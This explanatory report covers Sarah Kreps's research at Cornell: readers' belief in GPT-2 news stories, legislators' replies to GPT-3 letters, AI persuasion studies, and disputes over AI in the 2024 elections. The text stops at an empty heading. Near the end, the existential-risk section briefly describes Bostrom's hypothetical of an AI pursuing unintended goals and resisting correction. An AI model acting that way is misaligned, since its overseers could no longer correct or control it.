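# Sarah Kreps and the Cornell Brooks Tech Policy Institute: research on AI, misinformation and security

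## The institute and its director

The Cornell Brooks School Tech Policy Institute is a research center in Cornell University's Jeb E. Brooks School of Public Policy in Ithaca, New York. Its members study how new technologies affect national security and how governments should respond. Its director, Sarah Kreps, is a political scientist who holds the John L. Wetherill professorship in Cornell's Department of Government. Kreps became known in AI policy for experiments testing whether readers believe AI-written news stories and whether state legislators answer AI-written letters. She has also written about armed groups' use of AI and how much the public trusts the technology.

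### Founding, mission and people

The institute grew out of a concern that, as Kreps recalled, "technologies and strategies were moving faster than the policy wheels could turn." The quotation appears in India Education Diary's *Cornell University’s Brooks School Tech Policy Institute Explores Intersection of National Security*, which was online by May 2024 and is apparently a reprint of a Cornell article. The institute's stated mission is to bring engineers and scientists together with social scientists, and to connect both groups with the policymakers and industry leaders who have to deal with new security threats. Its five hubs cover artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, cryptocurrency, supercomputing and drones.

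That account gives the reason for the founding but no year. The Brooks School, named after the donor Jeb E. Brooks, dates from 2021, since Cornell Brooks School (2024) marked the school's third anniversary in mid-September 2024. An older biography, The National Interest's *Sarah Kreps*, lists her as director of Cornell's "Tech Policy Lab," which was probably the institute under an earlier name. If so, the work may have begun before the school was founded, but the institute took its present name no earlier than 2021.

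James Patton Rogers, the executive director, is a historian of weapons and war who specializes in drones. eCornell, Cornell's online teaching arm, credits Rogers with "overall strategic and operational leadership" of the institute. Rogers has advised the UN Security Council, the European Commission and the British Parliament, and works on keeping drones away from hostile states and armed groups. Cornell University's *BTPI leads NATO policy work on drone warfare* (2024) lists Kreps as "Co-Director", while eCornell's *Sarah Kreps*, a biography from 2026, lists her as director.

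The institute's fellows in 2024 included Jon McCandless, a postdoctoral researcher who was trying to turn his work on semiconductors into a business. At the institute he gave talks and wrote policy briefs on what new chips could mean for defense. Another fellow, Adi Rao, was a doctoral candidate in Cornell's government department and an associate at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its research for the US military. The institute also has junior fellows, and Kreps told India Education Diary that in 2024 more students wanted to work as research assistants than it could take. Kreps has also written and contributed to eCornell certificate courses for people outside the university.

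The institute also brings in outside speakers. In November 2025, the Cornell Brooks School Tech Policy Institute (2025) announced that Cornell had named Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, the former president of Iceland, a Messenger Lecturer for 2026. Cornell considers the lectureship its highest honor for scholarship with public impact.

### Funding and outside interests

A center whose mission includes working with industry and defense officials will have ties to both. These are the main ones:

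- NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme supports a project on the future of drone warfare on land, at sea and in the air. Rogers leads it with Dominika Kunertova of ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university. Cornell University also reported that the institute had received $65,000 in April 2024 to study military drones, without spelling out that NATO was the donor.
- The Jain Family Institute, a research nonprofit in New York, funded a paper in which Kreps and Rao set out a framework for regulating AI, according to India Education Diary.
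- Microsoft Research, the software company's research division, was a partner of Kreps and Rao on AI policy in 2024.
- Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of the man who started Craigslist, has made an award that the Cornell Brooks School Tech Policy Institute announced by November 2025.
- OpenAI, the company behind the language models in Kreps's main experiments, was a partner in her research on AI-written news.

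Kreps is also a senior fellow at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that favors Bitcoin-friendly policy. Its profile, *Sarah Kreps*, also lists her as a fellow of the financial technology initiative at Cornell's business school and mentions her articles on digital currencies and national security. The Tech Policy Institute is running a two-year study of American attitudes toward financial privacy with the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Fedi, a company that makes a Bitcoin app with privacy features. Cornell Brooks Public Policy described it as the first project to examine systematically how policy and enforcement affect the users and developers of privacy technologies.

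How much these ties matter depends on the topic. Fedi has a product to sell and would gain from a finding that Americans want more privacy, so readers of the financial privacy study should look closely at how the researchers worded the questions and whom they asked. It is harder to tell which findings an AI company would prefer. It might like to hear that its model is harmless, or equally that the model is dangerous enough to justify keeping it closed. The partnership with OpenAI is therefore a reason to check the design of the experiments, but readers can't tell from it which way to correct the results. The cryptocurrency ties have little bearing on the AI experiments.

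### From the Air Force to AI

Kreps served as an active-duty officer in the US Air Force from 1999 to 2003. She has an undergraduate degree from Harvard, a master's from Oxford and a doctorate from Georgetown. Her early research was on war, and she became a leading scholar of drones before she turned to AI. According to eCornell, she has held fellowships at the Council on Foreign Relations, Harvard's Kennedy School, West Point and the University of Virginia's Miller Center. She is also an adjunct professor of law at Cornell and a nonresident senior fellow in the AI and emerging technology program at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

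Kreps came to AI from security studies, which helps explain why she asks first who might misuse language models, and against whom. She is less concerned with whether an AI system might develop aims of its own, the question that occupies much of the AI safety field. The misuse she studies is mostly political: false news from a foreign government, fake letters from voters, and armed groups' use of cheap tools. During her sabbatical around 2024, she took calls from White House officials seeking advice on elections and democratic participation in an age of AI.

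Her newest book puts AI into a longer history. Kreps, in *Harnessing Disruption*, asks why rules so often lag behind inventions, and answers that disruption follows a recognizable cycle with five stages:

1. A technology emerges.
2. Some people give early warnings.
3. A crisis hits.
4. The problem gets onto the political agenda.
5. Institutions respond.

The response may work, as Kreps thinks it did with nuclear arms control, or it may fail or come too late, as with social media. Her other main cases are cryptocurrency and AI. She concludes that disruption is not dangerous in itself but will not necessarily correct itself. People who know which stage they are in, she argues, can act before the damage is permanent. She calls for cautious optimism and rejects the idea that nobody can control AI.

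Kreps's cycle is hard to apply before a crisis. The warnings that preceded a crisis are easy to identify afterward, but at the time policymakers have to decide which of many warnings deserve money and laws, and some of those warnings will come to nothing. History alone cannot settle that, but measurement can help. In the cycle's terms, Kreps's AI experiments are attempts to test an early warning before the crisis arrives.

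Oxford University Press is the publisher of Kreps's *Harnessing Disruption* (2027), which eCornell still listed as forthcoming in July 2026. Goodreads' *Book giveaway for Harnessing Disruption* (2026) gives September 1, 2026 as the release date, but in Britain the Portobello Bookshop lists the hardback for January 5, 2027. The book has therefore probably been available in the United States since September, while the print edition is not yet out in Britain.

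### Some terms

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it write new text. Suppose the text so far is "The senator voted against the." The model gives every word it knows a probability of coming next: perhaps 40% for "bill," 10% for "measure" and close to zero for "banana." The program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and does the calculation again with the longer text. After a few hundred rounds there is a news story. (In practice the units are often pieces of words, but the principle is the same.)

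The probabilities come from the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, the program predicts each next word in an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch it adjusts the parameters slightly to make the words people wrote more probable. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has 1.5 billion, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. Kreps ran her main experiments on these two models. Both write far less well than today's models, and in their original form they only continued the text a user gave them, without the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions.

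This kind of training does not include fact-checking. True statements often get high probabilities because people often write them, but a false statement in the right style can get an equally high probability. This is why researchers worried early on that language models would make false news easy to produce.

Misinformation is false or misleading information. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive people. If a government agent invents a report that a port has closed, that is disinformation. If a reader believes the report and forwards it to a friend, the friend gets misinformation, though the words may be identical. The distinction matters for the experiments because a researcher who shows people a false story can measure whether they believe it, but not whether anyone would bother to run a campaign with such stories or whether it would reach many readers.

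In a survey experiment, researchers randomly show respondents different material and compare their answers. Half might read a real news story and half a machine-written one, then rate how believable it was. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from small chance differences. A gap in the ratings too large to be explained by those differences must then come from the stories.

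A finding of "no significant difference" between a real story and a machine-written one may mean that the two work equally well, or only that the study had too few readers to detect a modest gap. If 500 people read each story, and 66% believe the real one and 60% the machine-written one, the gap is 6 percentage points. The usual margin of error for a gap between two groups of that size is also about 6 points, so the researchers could barely tell the difference from chance.

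A field experiment also relies on random assignment, but its subjects are going about their ordinary work and usually don't know they are taking part. Researchers might send different letters to different politicians and count the replies. The great advantage is that they observe behavior. A survey respondent knows she is in a study, reads what the researcher puts in front of her, and loses nothing by answering carelessly, whereas a politician's office that replies to a letter has spent time on it. But the researchers see only the reply and must guess the reason for it. They have also taken up people's time without asking, which raises an ethical problem that surveys mostly avoid.

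In survey experiments, Kreps and her colleagues tested whether readers could tell GPT-2's news stories from real ones. In a field experiment, they sent state legislators letters written by people and by GPT-3, and compared how often each kind got a reply. For a policy report, Kreps considered how terrorists, hackers and drug traffickers could use publicly available AI tools. In her studies of public trust, she and her colleagues described a "trust paradox" in which people are more willing to use an AI technology than to trust it.

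## Can readers tell GPT-2 news stories from real ones?

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, it released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. Nobody knew how likely these uses were, and Kreps's first AI experiments were part of OpenAI's attempt to find out before it released the full model.

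### Four releases and four partners

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, so that it could study the risks between releases. The version with 124 million parameters (124M) came out in February, 355M in May, 774M in August and 1.5B in November. (OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117M and 345M, so these models appear under both sets of numbers.) In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the process, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that the delay also gave the public time to get used to trusting text a little less. OpenAI could only delay access to the model, because other groups could replicate it. By August 2019, it had spoken with more than five that had done so.

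Four outside partners studied the model in the meantime:

- Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models.
- The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied misuse by extremists. Its researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models mostly kept to the ideology of their sources.
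- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in the model's output.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after someone had trained it further on specialized material.

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) discloses that Cornell received early access to GPT-2 in kind, under a non-disclosure agreement. Kreps paid for the research from her own research funds. Miles McCain had founded Politiwatch, a group outside Cornell, and Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI. Kreps and McCain also co-wrote OpenAI's report, so its favorable account of their results is not independent.

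OpenAI's model agreement required partners to submit a manuscript for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. They also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. This gave an interested company a lot of control, though Kreps and her colleagues put their data and code in a public archive where others can check the analysis.

### One real story and eleven imitations

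For the first experiment, Kreps and McCain used a New York Times report from May 2019, in which North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations warned that the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, the Wise Honest, could endanger disarmament talks. They gave GPT-2 the opening of the report and had it write the rest. They tested three model sizes (355M, 774M and 1.5B parameters), with about 500 people for each. Each person read either the original story or a GPT-2 version and rated it very credible, somewhat credible, not very credible or not at all credible.

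The imitations were better than GPT-2's typical output because the researchers generated 20 or 25 continuations at a time and kept only the best few. They discarded those with bad grammar, factual errors or a wandering topic, such as one that went from the ship to "a glorious Easter cake."

Several errors still got through the selection. The article's online *Appendix* (2020) gives two examples of mistakes the selection was meant to remove, but both appear in stories that respondents read. In one, Congressman Ted Lieu chairs a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee," which does not exist. In the other, DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, is said to stand for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Even the largest model produced a story about a nonexistent 1979 treaty between the United States and North Korea.

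About 66% of readers rated the 355M GPT-2 model's stories credible. The figure was around 75% for the two larger models, which Solaiman and colleagues describe as statistically similar to the rating of the real article. One of the 774M stories was rated more credible than the original. The gap was wider in an early group that OpenAI cited in August 2019, in which 72% found the GPT-2 stories credible and 83% found the Times article credible.

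"Statistically similar" is a weak result because each text had only about 100 to 125 readers, which puts the margin of error for the gap between GPT-2 and the Times at around 12 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence against a very large gap, but it could easily have missed one of 5 or 10 points. Every imitation also began with the Times's own opening, so anyone who judged a story after skimming the first paragraph was mostly judging text from the Times.

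### Party loyalty and a warning label

The second experiment had 1,506 respondents and covered a subject on which Americans already had strong opinions, the caravans of Central American migrants heading for the US border. The researchers started from three real stories, one from the left (Huffington Post), one from the center (Associated Press) and one from the right (Fox News). Each story had three versions: the original, a continuation by the 1.5B model, and the same continuation under a warning. This 3×3 design had nine groups. Two people ranked 20 of the model's outputs for quality, and the researchers used the best.

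Even the best GPT-2 stories contained odd details. The continuation of the Associated Press story ends with the president of Ukraine, and the one based on Fox News mentions law enforcement "inside NASA."

As Kreps, McCain and Brundage put it in a summary for the American Political Science Association, partisans found the original story from their own side most credible, although nobody had told them which outlet it came from. The warning worked unevenly:

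- Republicans readily accepted it on the story derived from the Huffington Post.
- Democrats also lowered their rating of the Huffington Post imitation when it carried the warning.
- Democrats' rating of the Fox News imitation did not move, because it was low to begin with.

People with college degrees and people who read news online every day were generally less credulous. The daily readers were also better at telling the GPT-2 version from the original.

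The warning told readers that the article might contain false information, doctored images, quotations out of context or AI-generated content, so a drop in credibility could be a reaction to any of these. The researchers also did not put the warning on a real story, so they could not tell whether it helps readers sort true from false or just makes them distrust any story that carries it. A platform deciding whether to use such labels mainly needs to know which of these effects they have.

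None of the stories changed what people thought about immigration levels, either by persuading them or by provoking a backlash. Republicans favored a border wall and Democrats opposed it, whatever they had read.

This null result is fairly weak evidence. The study split 1,506 people into nine groups of about 167, each with roughly 47 Republicans and 78 Democrats. On a yes-or-no question that splits Republicans evenly, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 47 is about 20 percentage points. Pooling groups narrows the margin, but an effect of 5 points would still be hard to detect. The study also had no group that read nothing, so the researchers could compare the effects of different caravan stories but couldn't measure the effect of reading one at all.

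### Stories that nobody picked

For the third experiment, the researchers stopped choosing stories by hand. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of the same Times report. A short program called StoryCleaner then deleted advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished last sentences, but it did not reject any stories. For each model, about 200 people each read a different story.

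This is the experiment in Appendix E of OpenAI's report, dated October 2019. Its number of stories, program, sample size and October dates match those of the third experiment in the published article.

Respondents rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings, giving a sum from 3 to 12, and subtracted 2 to get a score from 1 to 10, which they called the credibility index. For example, a reader who found a story somewhat believable (3), not very accurate (2) and very clear (4) would give it an index of 3 + 2 + 4 - 2 = 7.

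| Model | Mean credibility index | Equivalent average rating (1-4) |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774M | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 2.97 |

A rating of 3 means "somewhat," so the typical reader of the largest model's unselected output found it somewhat believable, accurate and clear. The increase from the 355M model to the 774M model was statistically significant. The further increase of 0.19 points from 774M to 1.5B was not, and is equivalent to 19 in 100 readers raising one of their three ratings by one point.

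Readers' comments help explain the scores. Many could not follow the story's logic, and one complained that it described two "long and bitter nuclear wars" between the United States and North Korea. Solaiman and colleagues report that other respondents noticed inaccuracies or missing sources but still justified their scores by saying the story was plausible, and that believability mattered more to them than accuracy.

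### How the scores entered OpenAI's decision

In August 2019, OpenAI said the early Cornell result had made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models, though it released the 774M model in the same announcement. But in November, it wrote that the new scores made it more inclined to release the 1.5B model, since "the incremental increase in human-perceived credibility relative to 774M seems low." Its other reasons were that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, that people had found many good uses for the smaller models, and that determined outsiders could build their own copy anyway.

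I think the argument was sound within its limits. The 774M model was already public, so what mattered was how much worse the last release could make things, and for this kind of news story it was probably only slightly worse. Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become statistically significant with more respondents, but a real difference of 0.19 would still be small.

Average scores could hide an important difference between the models, since a propagandist would use a model's best stories and throw away the rest, but the evidence for one is thin. Nineteen of 200 readers gave the 1.5B model's story top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 of 200 for the 774M model, a difference that chance could easily explain. A later test in the article's *Appendix*, which compared the whole spread of scores, also detected no difference.

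The bigger weakness is in comparing each model only with the one before, because a company can then approve a long series of small increases without ever considering the total. From the 355M model to the 1.5B model, the index rose by 0.84, a significant increase. Credibility scores for news stories also have little to do with phishing or impersonation, two of OpenAI's original worries.

### Does "credible" mean "undetected"?

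The article's best-known conclusion is that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" AI-written text from human writing. But the experiments measured whether readers found the stories credible, and none of the three surveys included a question about whether a person or a machine had written them. A reader can believe a story despite suspecting that a machine wrote it, or disbelieve one that a person obviously wrote. In the early group, 17% of readers did not find the real Times article credible, and presumably few of them thought a computer had written it.

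In their September 2020 working paper, Kreps, McCain and Brundage described the first experiment as a test of "human detection." In the journal version two months later, they called it a test of "human perceptions," but their conclusion about whether readers could tell GPT-2 stories from real ones stayed the same.

In the third experiment, respondents explained their ratings in their own words. Some suspected "fake news," but none wrote that the story lacked a human author. Their explanations are decent evidence that they did not spontaneously suspect a machine. Kreps and McCain added in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that readers can spot errors in AI text and still conclude that the story is authentic. But few people in 2019 knew that a program could write a news story, and respondents who didn't raise the possibility unprompted might still have been able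 to detect it.

Other researchers had tested directly whether people could identify machine-written text, and Solaiman and colleagues describe two such tests. In one, by Gehrmann and colleagues, untrained people identified it 54% of the time, and 72% of the time with a tool that highlighted suspicious words. In the other, by Ippolito and colleagues, paid online workers did about as well as chance, while university students who had first gone through several examples together did much better. The headline claim is therefore roughly right for untrained readers in 2019, though the support comes as much from these studies as from Kreps's.

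The hand-picking of GPT-2's stories is a separate problem. Kreps and her coauthors reply that a real propagandist with decent English and some time would also pick the best outputs, which is fair, and that the stories in their third experiment weren't hand-picked. But that experiment included no human-written story, so it only compared the three models with each other. The comparison between GPT-2 and the Times relies entirely on hand-picked stories.

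All the respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Women, Democrats and college graduates were overrepresented. Between 53% and 64% of respondents had a degree, compared with about a third of the population. Kreps and McCain argue that educated readers should be more discerning, so the experiments may understate how credulous the public is. Graduates were less credulous in the second experiment, which gives this some support. But people paid by the task have a reason to hurry, and readers who hurry miss things. I'm not confident which effect is larger.

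Stories by newer models are harder to spot because they contain far fewer mistakes like the imaginary committees and treaties that were readers' best clues with GPT-2. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Industrialized Deception*, describe how AI-generated content has improved since their 2024 survey. They have also built JudgeGPT, a platform for testing how people perceive AI-written news, and RogueGPT, which generates the test stories under controlled conditions. Researchers can use such tools to repeat the test as models change, rather than relying on a one-off survey from 2019.

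### Persuasion with newer models

Kreps and her colleagues distinguished between a story's credibility and its ability to change minds. They suggested that propaganda tailored to particular groups might change views where their stories had not. In the Brookings piece, Kreps and McCain also warned against taking too much comfort from the null result, because Russia's 2016 operation aimed to entrench existing views, and a flood of fake news might make citizens stop listening.

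Later experiments were large enough to detect much smaller effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

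Conversation accounts for only part of the persuasive effect. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead, and conversation was 41% more effective than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more effective with GPT-4.5. Those figures imply that the messages alone moved opinions by about 7 points, so AI-written text can change political views without conversation, at least for a while.

The GPT-2 experiment was not necessarily flawed. Its stories reported events rather than arguing for a policy, and GPT-2 could not follow an instruction to persuade. Opinions on immigration were also among the most entrenched in American politics, and probably harder to shift than opinions on many of the 707 British issues. Given the margins above, the researchers could also have missed an effect of 7 points. The null result holds for GPT-2's caravan stories, but it is out of date as a general statement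 about AI-written text and political opinion.

Tailoring has so far proved less important than Kreps and her colleagues suspected. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Facts and evidence had a much larger effect. Models told to pack the conversation with them moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Readers tended to overlook GPT-2's accidental false statements, but in these conversations much of the persuasion seems to come from the claims, whether true or false.

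*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the research from opinions to behavior, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. These experiments don't address how a propagandist would get people into the conversation. Hackenburg's participants were paid to start one, although they stayed for an average of seven turns when two would have earned them the fee. A fake news story is less persuasive, but it can reach people who haven't agreed to a conversation.

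## AI-written letters to legislators and the threat to democracy

In 2020, Kreps and Douglas Kriner, another Cornell political scientist, tested whether state legislators would answer letters written by GPT-3. They were worried about astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support, for example by sending many messages that seem to come from separate citizens. A fake news story has to find readers, whereas a letter to a politician goes to a public address where staff open the mail.

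### 32,398 emails

Students connected with the Cornell Political Union wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that the researchers gave GPT-3 twelve letters as examples, one for each side of each issue. GPT-3 then wrote 100 new letters for each position, or 1,200 in all.

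The researchers made up senders from common first names in Social Security records and common surnames in census data. They phoned about 30 offices in seven states to ask how much email the offices got, so that the study's emails wouldn't look like spam. A program then sent each legislator about five emails, one every other day. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) reports that 32,398 emails went to more than 7,100 legislators, who on average got equal numbers of human-written and AI-written letters.

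Legislators answered 17.3% of the students' letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's. The gap is 1.9 percentage points, so the AI letters got about 11% fewer replies (1.9 / 17.3). With roughly 16,200 letters of each kind, that is about 2,800 replies against 2,500. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.173 × 0.827 / 16,200 + 0.154 × 0.846 / 16,200) ≈ 0.0041,

or 0.41 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.7 points. (This is only approximate, because it treats all the emails as independent although each office got several.) GPT-3 was therefore at a real but small disadvantage.

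The results differed by issue, as Kreps and Kriner explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*:

- On gun control and health, the reply rates were virtually identical.
- On education, the AI letters got more replies, but the difference was not statistically significant.
- On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the AI letters got fewer replies.

They put the shortfall on the last three issues at 4%, but at 2% in a later essay. The higher figure fits the overall result better, because if three issues show almost no gap and the average is 1.9 points, the other three must average nearly 4. Assuming the students' letters on those issues got replies at about their usual rate, GPT-3's letters got over a fifth fewer. "Virtually identical" is also a little generous, because each issue had only about 2,700 letters of each kind, which puts the margin of error at about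 2 points.

### What a reply means

Kreps and Kriner reasoned that busy legislators would not answer a robotic or nonsensical message, so similar reply rates meant that offices found the AI letters almost as credible as the human ones. But offices also ignored more than 80% of the students' letters, presumably for reasons other than suspecting that a machine wrote them. An office may ignore a letter because it is short of staff or doesn't recognize the sender's name. It may also answer every letter with a template, without considering who wrote the letter.

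One legislator replied despite noticing something odd in a gun control letter written by GPT-3, in which "Rebecca Johnson" was a single father. The legislator agreed with the letter's view of the Second Amendment, asked whether Rebecca was really the writer's name, and requested a meeting. The study counted this reply as a success for GPT-3.

If legislators' offices never answered letters they recognized as machine-written, and otherwise treated AI and human letters alike, then they recognized about 11% of the AI letters they would otherwise have answered. The true share could be higher, since some offices may have answered despite their suspicions, or lower, since some may have ignored GPT-3's letters because they found them dull.

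The human letters came from a team of college students posing as voters in districts where they mostly didn't live, so the experiment compared two kinds of astroturfing and had no letters from real constituents. GPT-3 did nearly as well as the students. The experiment didn't test how either would compare with actual voters, but the gap might be wider, because the clues that legislators described afterward could also expose a student's letter. Some noticed that a letter contained nothing about the district. Others represented so few people that an unfamiliar name made them suspicious, or said that their constituents didn't write like that.

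Other clues came from the model, which could be bland or repetitive, get facts wrong, or drift from its assigned position, especially in right-wing letters on guns. Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. John Kaehny of Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group, told Gothamist that a malicious sender could also take names from a voter database, which would remove the unfamiliar name as a clue. The 2020 gap is therefore a poor guide to how today's models would do.

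The replies show that GPT-3 could take up an office's time, but Kreps and Kriner did not test whether its letters changed any legislator's priorities or votes.

### The complaint from West Virginia

Daniel Linville, who chairs the technology committee in West Virginia's House of Delegates, objected that the researchers had deceived him and his colleagues. He also said he could not get the professors to answer his questions. The columnist Erick Erickson repeated the complaint in *Probably needs to be a law* (The Intermountain, 2023) and called the legislators victims. Many legislators have little or no staff and do constituent work around a day job. Erickson wrongly wrote that AI had produced all the letters. Students wrote half of them, but the objection applies equally to those.

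Legislators sent about 5,300 replies to voters who did not exist. If each took ten minutes, that is nearly 900 hours of work. In their defense, the researchers put the design through an extra ethics review at the university and told legislators afterward what they had done. Deception was also hard to avoid, since an office that knew about the test would have read its mail differently. These are fair defenses of the method, but they don't excuse leaving a legislator's questions unanswered, if that happened.

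### Representation, accountability and trust

In their 2023 essay "How AI Threatens Democracy," Kreps and Kriner build on these results to argue more broadly that generative AI, which produces new text, images or video, threatens three things that democracy depends on.

Officials can represent the public only if they know what it wants. Many letters about an issue used to show that people cared about it, because letters took effort to write. AI removes that effort, both for letters and for the public comments that American agencies invite before they make rules.

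Their example is from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic alike. It received 21.7 million comments. An astroturfing campaign for repeal produced more than 8 million, and one college student who opposed repeal produced 7 million with a script. New York's attorney general later fined companies that had used the names of fake and dead people, as Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) recounts. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6% of the comments were unique and just seven texts accounted for 38% of the total. A language model would remove that clue by wording every comment differently. (Blackwood attributes the 2017 comments to language models, but software that repeats seven texts 8 million times is much simpler than that.)

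The case is better evidence about detecting fake comments than about their influence. The FCC repealed the rules that December, but its leadership had wanted to do so before the comments came in. Marcum and Paine (2026), who have both handled public comments as federal officials, also point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they get. If an agency follows the law, a million copies of an argument count for about as much as one. Fake comments can still bury the few that contain useful information, and they give politicians and reporters a false number to cite.

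Voters can hold officials accountable only if they know what the officials did. The Russian operatives who posed as Americans in 2016 made small grammatical errors, but anyone with ChatGPT can write like a native speaker. Kreps and Kriner fear that a steady stream of false claims, tailored to particular groups, could distort what voters believe about their representatives so much that elections no longer hold them accountable.

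People surrounded by fakes may stop believing anything, or believe only their own party. Kreps gave the same warning to the White House's science advisers in May 2023. Her slides, *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation* (Kreps, 2023), described the risk that people "believe everything…or worse, nothing at all."

The last two arguments do not fit together well. Kreps and Kriner concede that misinformation does not necessarily change minds, as with the GPT-2 stories, but false claims can hardly ruin accountability unless many voters believe them. Trust could suffer even if nobody believed the fakes, but that needs testing. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study how AI-written letters affect people's political attitudes and behavior.

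### Would the remedies work?

The essay recommends software that detects AI text, better rules at AI companies, and teaching the public to recognize AI writing and check doubtful claims. Kreps and Kriner also suggest that legislators rely less on mail and more on polls and town meetings.

They cite detection software that is close to 90% accurate. If an office received 10,000 letters, 1,000 of them written by AI, and the software were right 90% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 900 AI letters and 900 written by people. An office that deleted every flagged letter would be ignoring 900 constituents.

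Many of the AI letters may come from real constituents. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had people draft public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier at every level of education, and raters thought the comments were better, but it did not improve people's understanding of the policy. Arsenault and Kreps suggest that AI could help less-educated citizens write comments that officials take seriously. Filtering out AI text would remove that help. An office mainly needs to know whether the sender exists and agrees with the letter, and detection software cannot determine either.

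In the experiment behind *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of the people who saw an AI label believed it, but the label had no significant effect on how much the message persuaded them. Voters may still have a right to know when a message is AI-generated.

### Existential risk

Kreps and Kriner begin their essay by setting aside the fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence, which they call "neither plausibly imminent, nor necessarily plausible." Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is programmed to make as many paperclips as possible and eliminates everything in its way. They then turn to harms they consider immediate.

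This is a choice of subject more than an argument. Bostrom's story illustrates the worry that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers did not intend and resist correction, which the essay does not address. "Not imminent" was also a judgment about the AI of 2023, and it needs revisiting as the systems improve.

Kreps does not seem to have publicly changed her view since. The cautious optimism of *Harnessing Disruption* is consistent with the essay, but the book is about how institutions respond, not whether an AI system could escape control.

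### Did AI change the 2024 elections?

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan dispute the argument about elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reviewed every case in a database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. In 39 of the 78, nobody was trying to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice. For the other 39, they estimated that a similar fake would have cost at most a few hundred dollars without AI.

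They also argue that distribution is the bottleneck for misinformation, and that demand matters more than supply. People look for claims that suit their views and will accept a crude fake if they already agree with it. More misinformation mostly reaches the same partisans. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants also showed restraint. They mostly made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because they wanted to limit legal and reputational risks.

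A database of known cases is bound to miss some, especially AI-written text, which is much harder to spot than a fake video. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* argues more broadly that there is too little data to declare 2024 "the AI election that wasn't." That is fair, but there is also too little data to claim that AI did great damage. On the available evidence, Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that deepfakes mattered less in 2024 than people had feared.

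Their reasoning applies poorly to letters, however. Sending a letter to a public email address costs almost nothing. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one video, but not for each of 20,000 different letters. AI therefore saves the most money in campaigns that send many different letters, which is the kind Kreps and Kriner tested in their experiment.

In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) accept that attention should move on from the 2024 elections, but they still predict slower damage to democracy. They warn that AI may replace communication between citizens and politicians, help concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy is left, and further weaken trustworthy news media. Only the first of these is close to Kreps and Kriner's concerns, and better detection would do nothing about the other two. Kreps and Kriner also want officials to work closely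 with AI companies, whereas Jackson and Woolley want policymakers to rely less on the industry's views.

Kreps doubts that legislation can keep up. More than two dozen states had passed laws on election deepfakes by April 2026, but most of these laws only require disclosure. She calls such laws "a noble effort" in The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), but says that legislators will be "addressing yesterday's problems."

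### Comments and letters since ChatGPT

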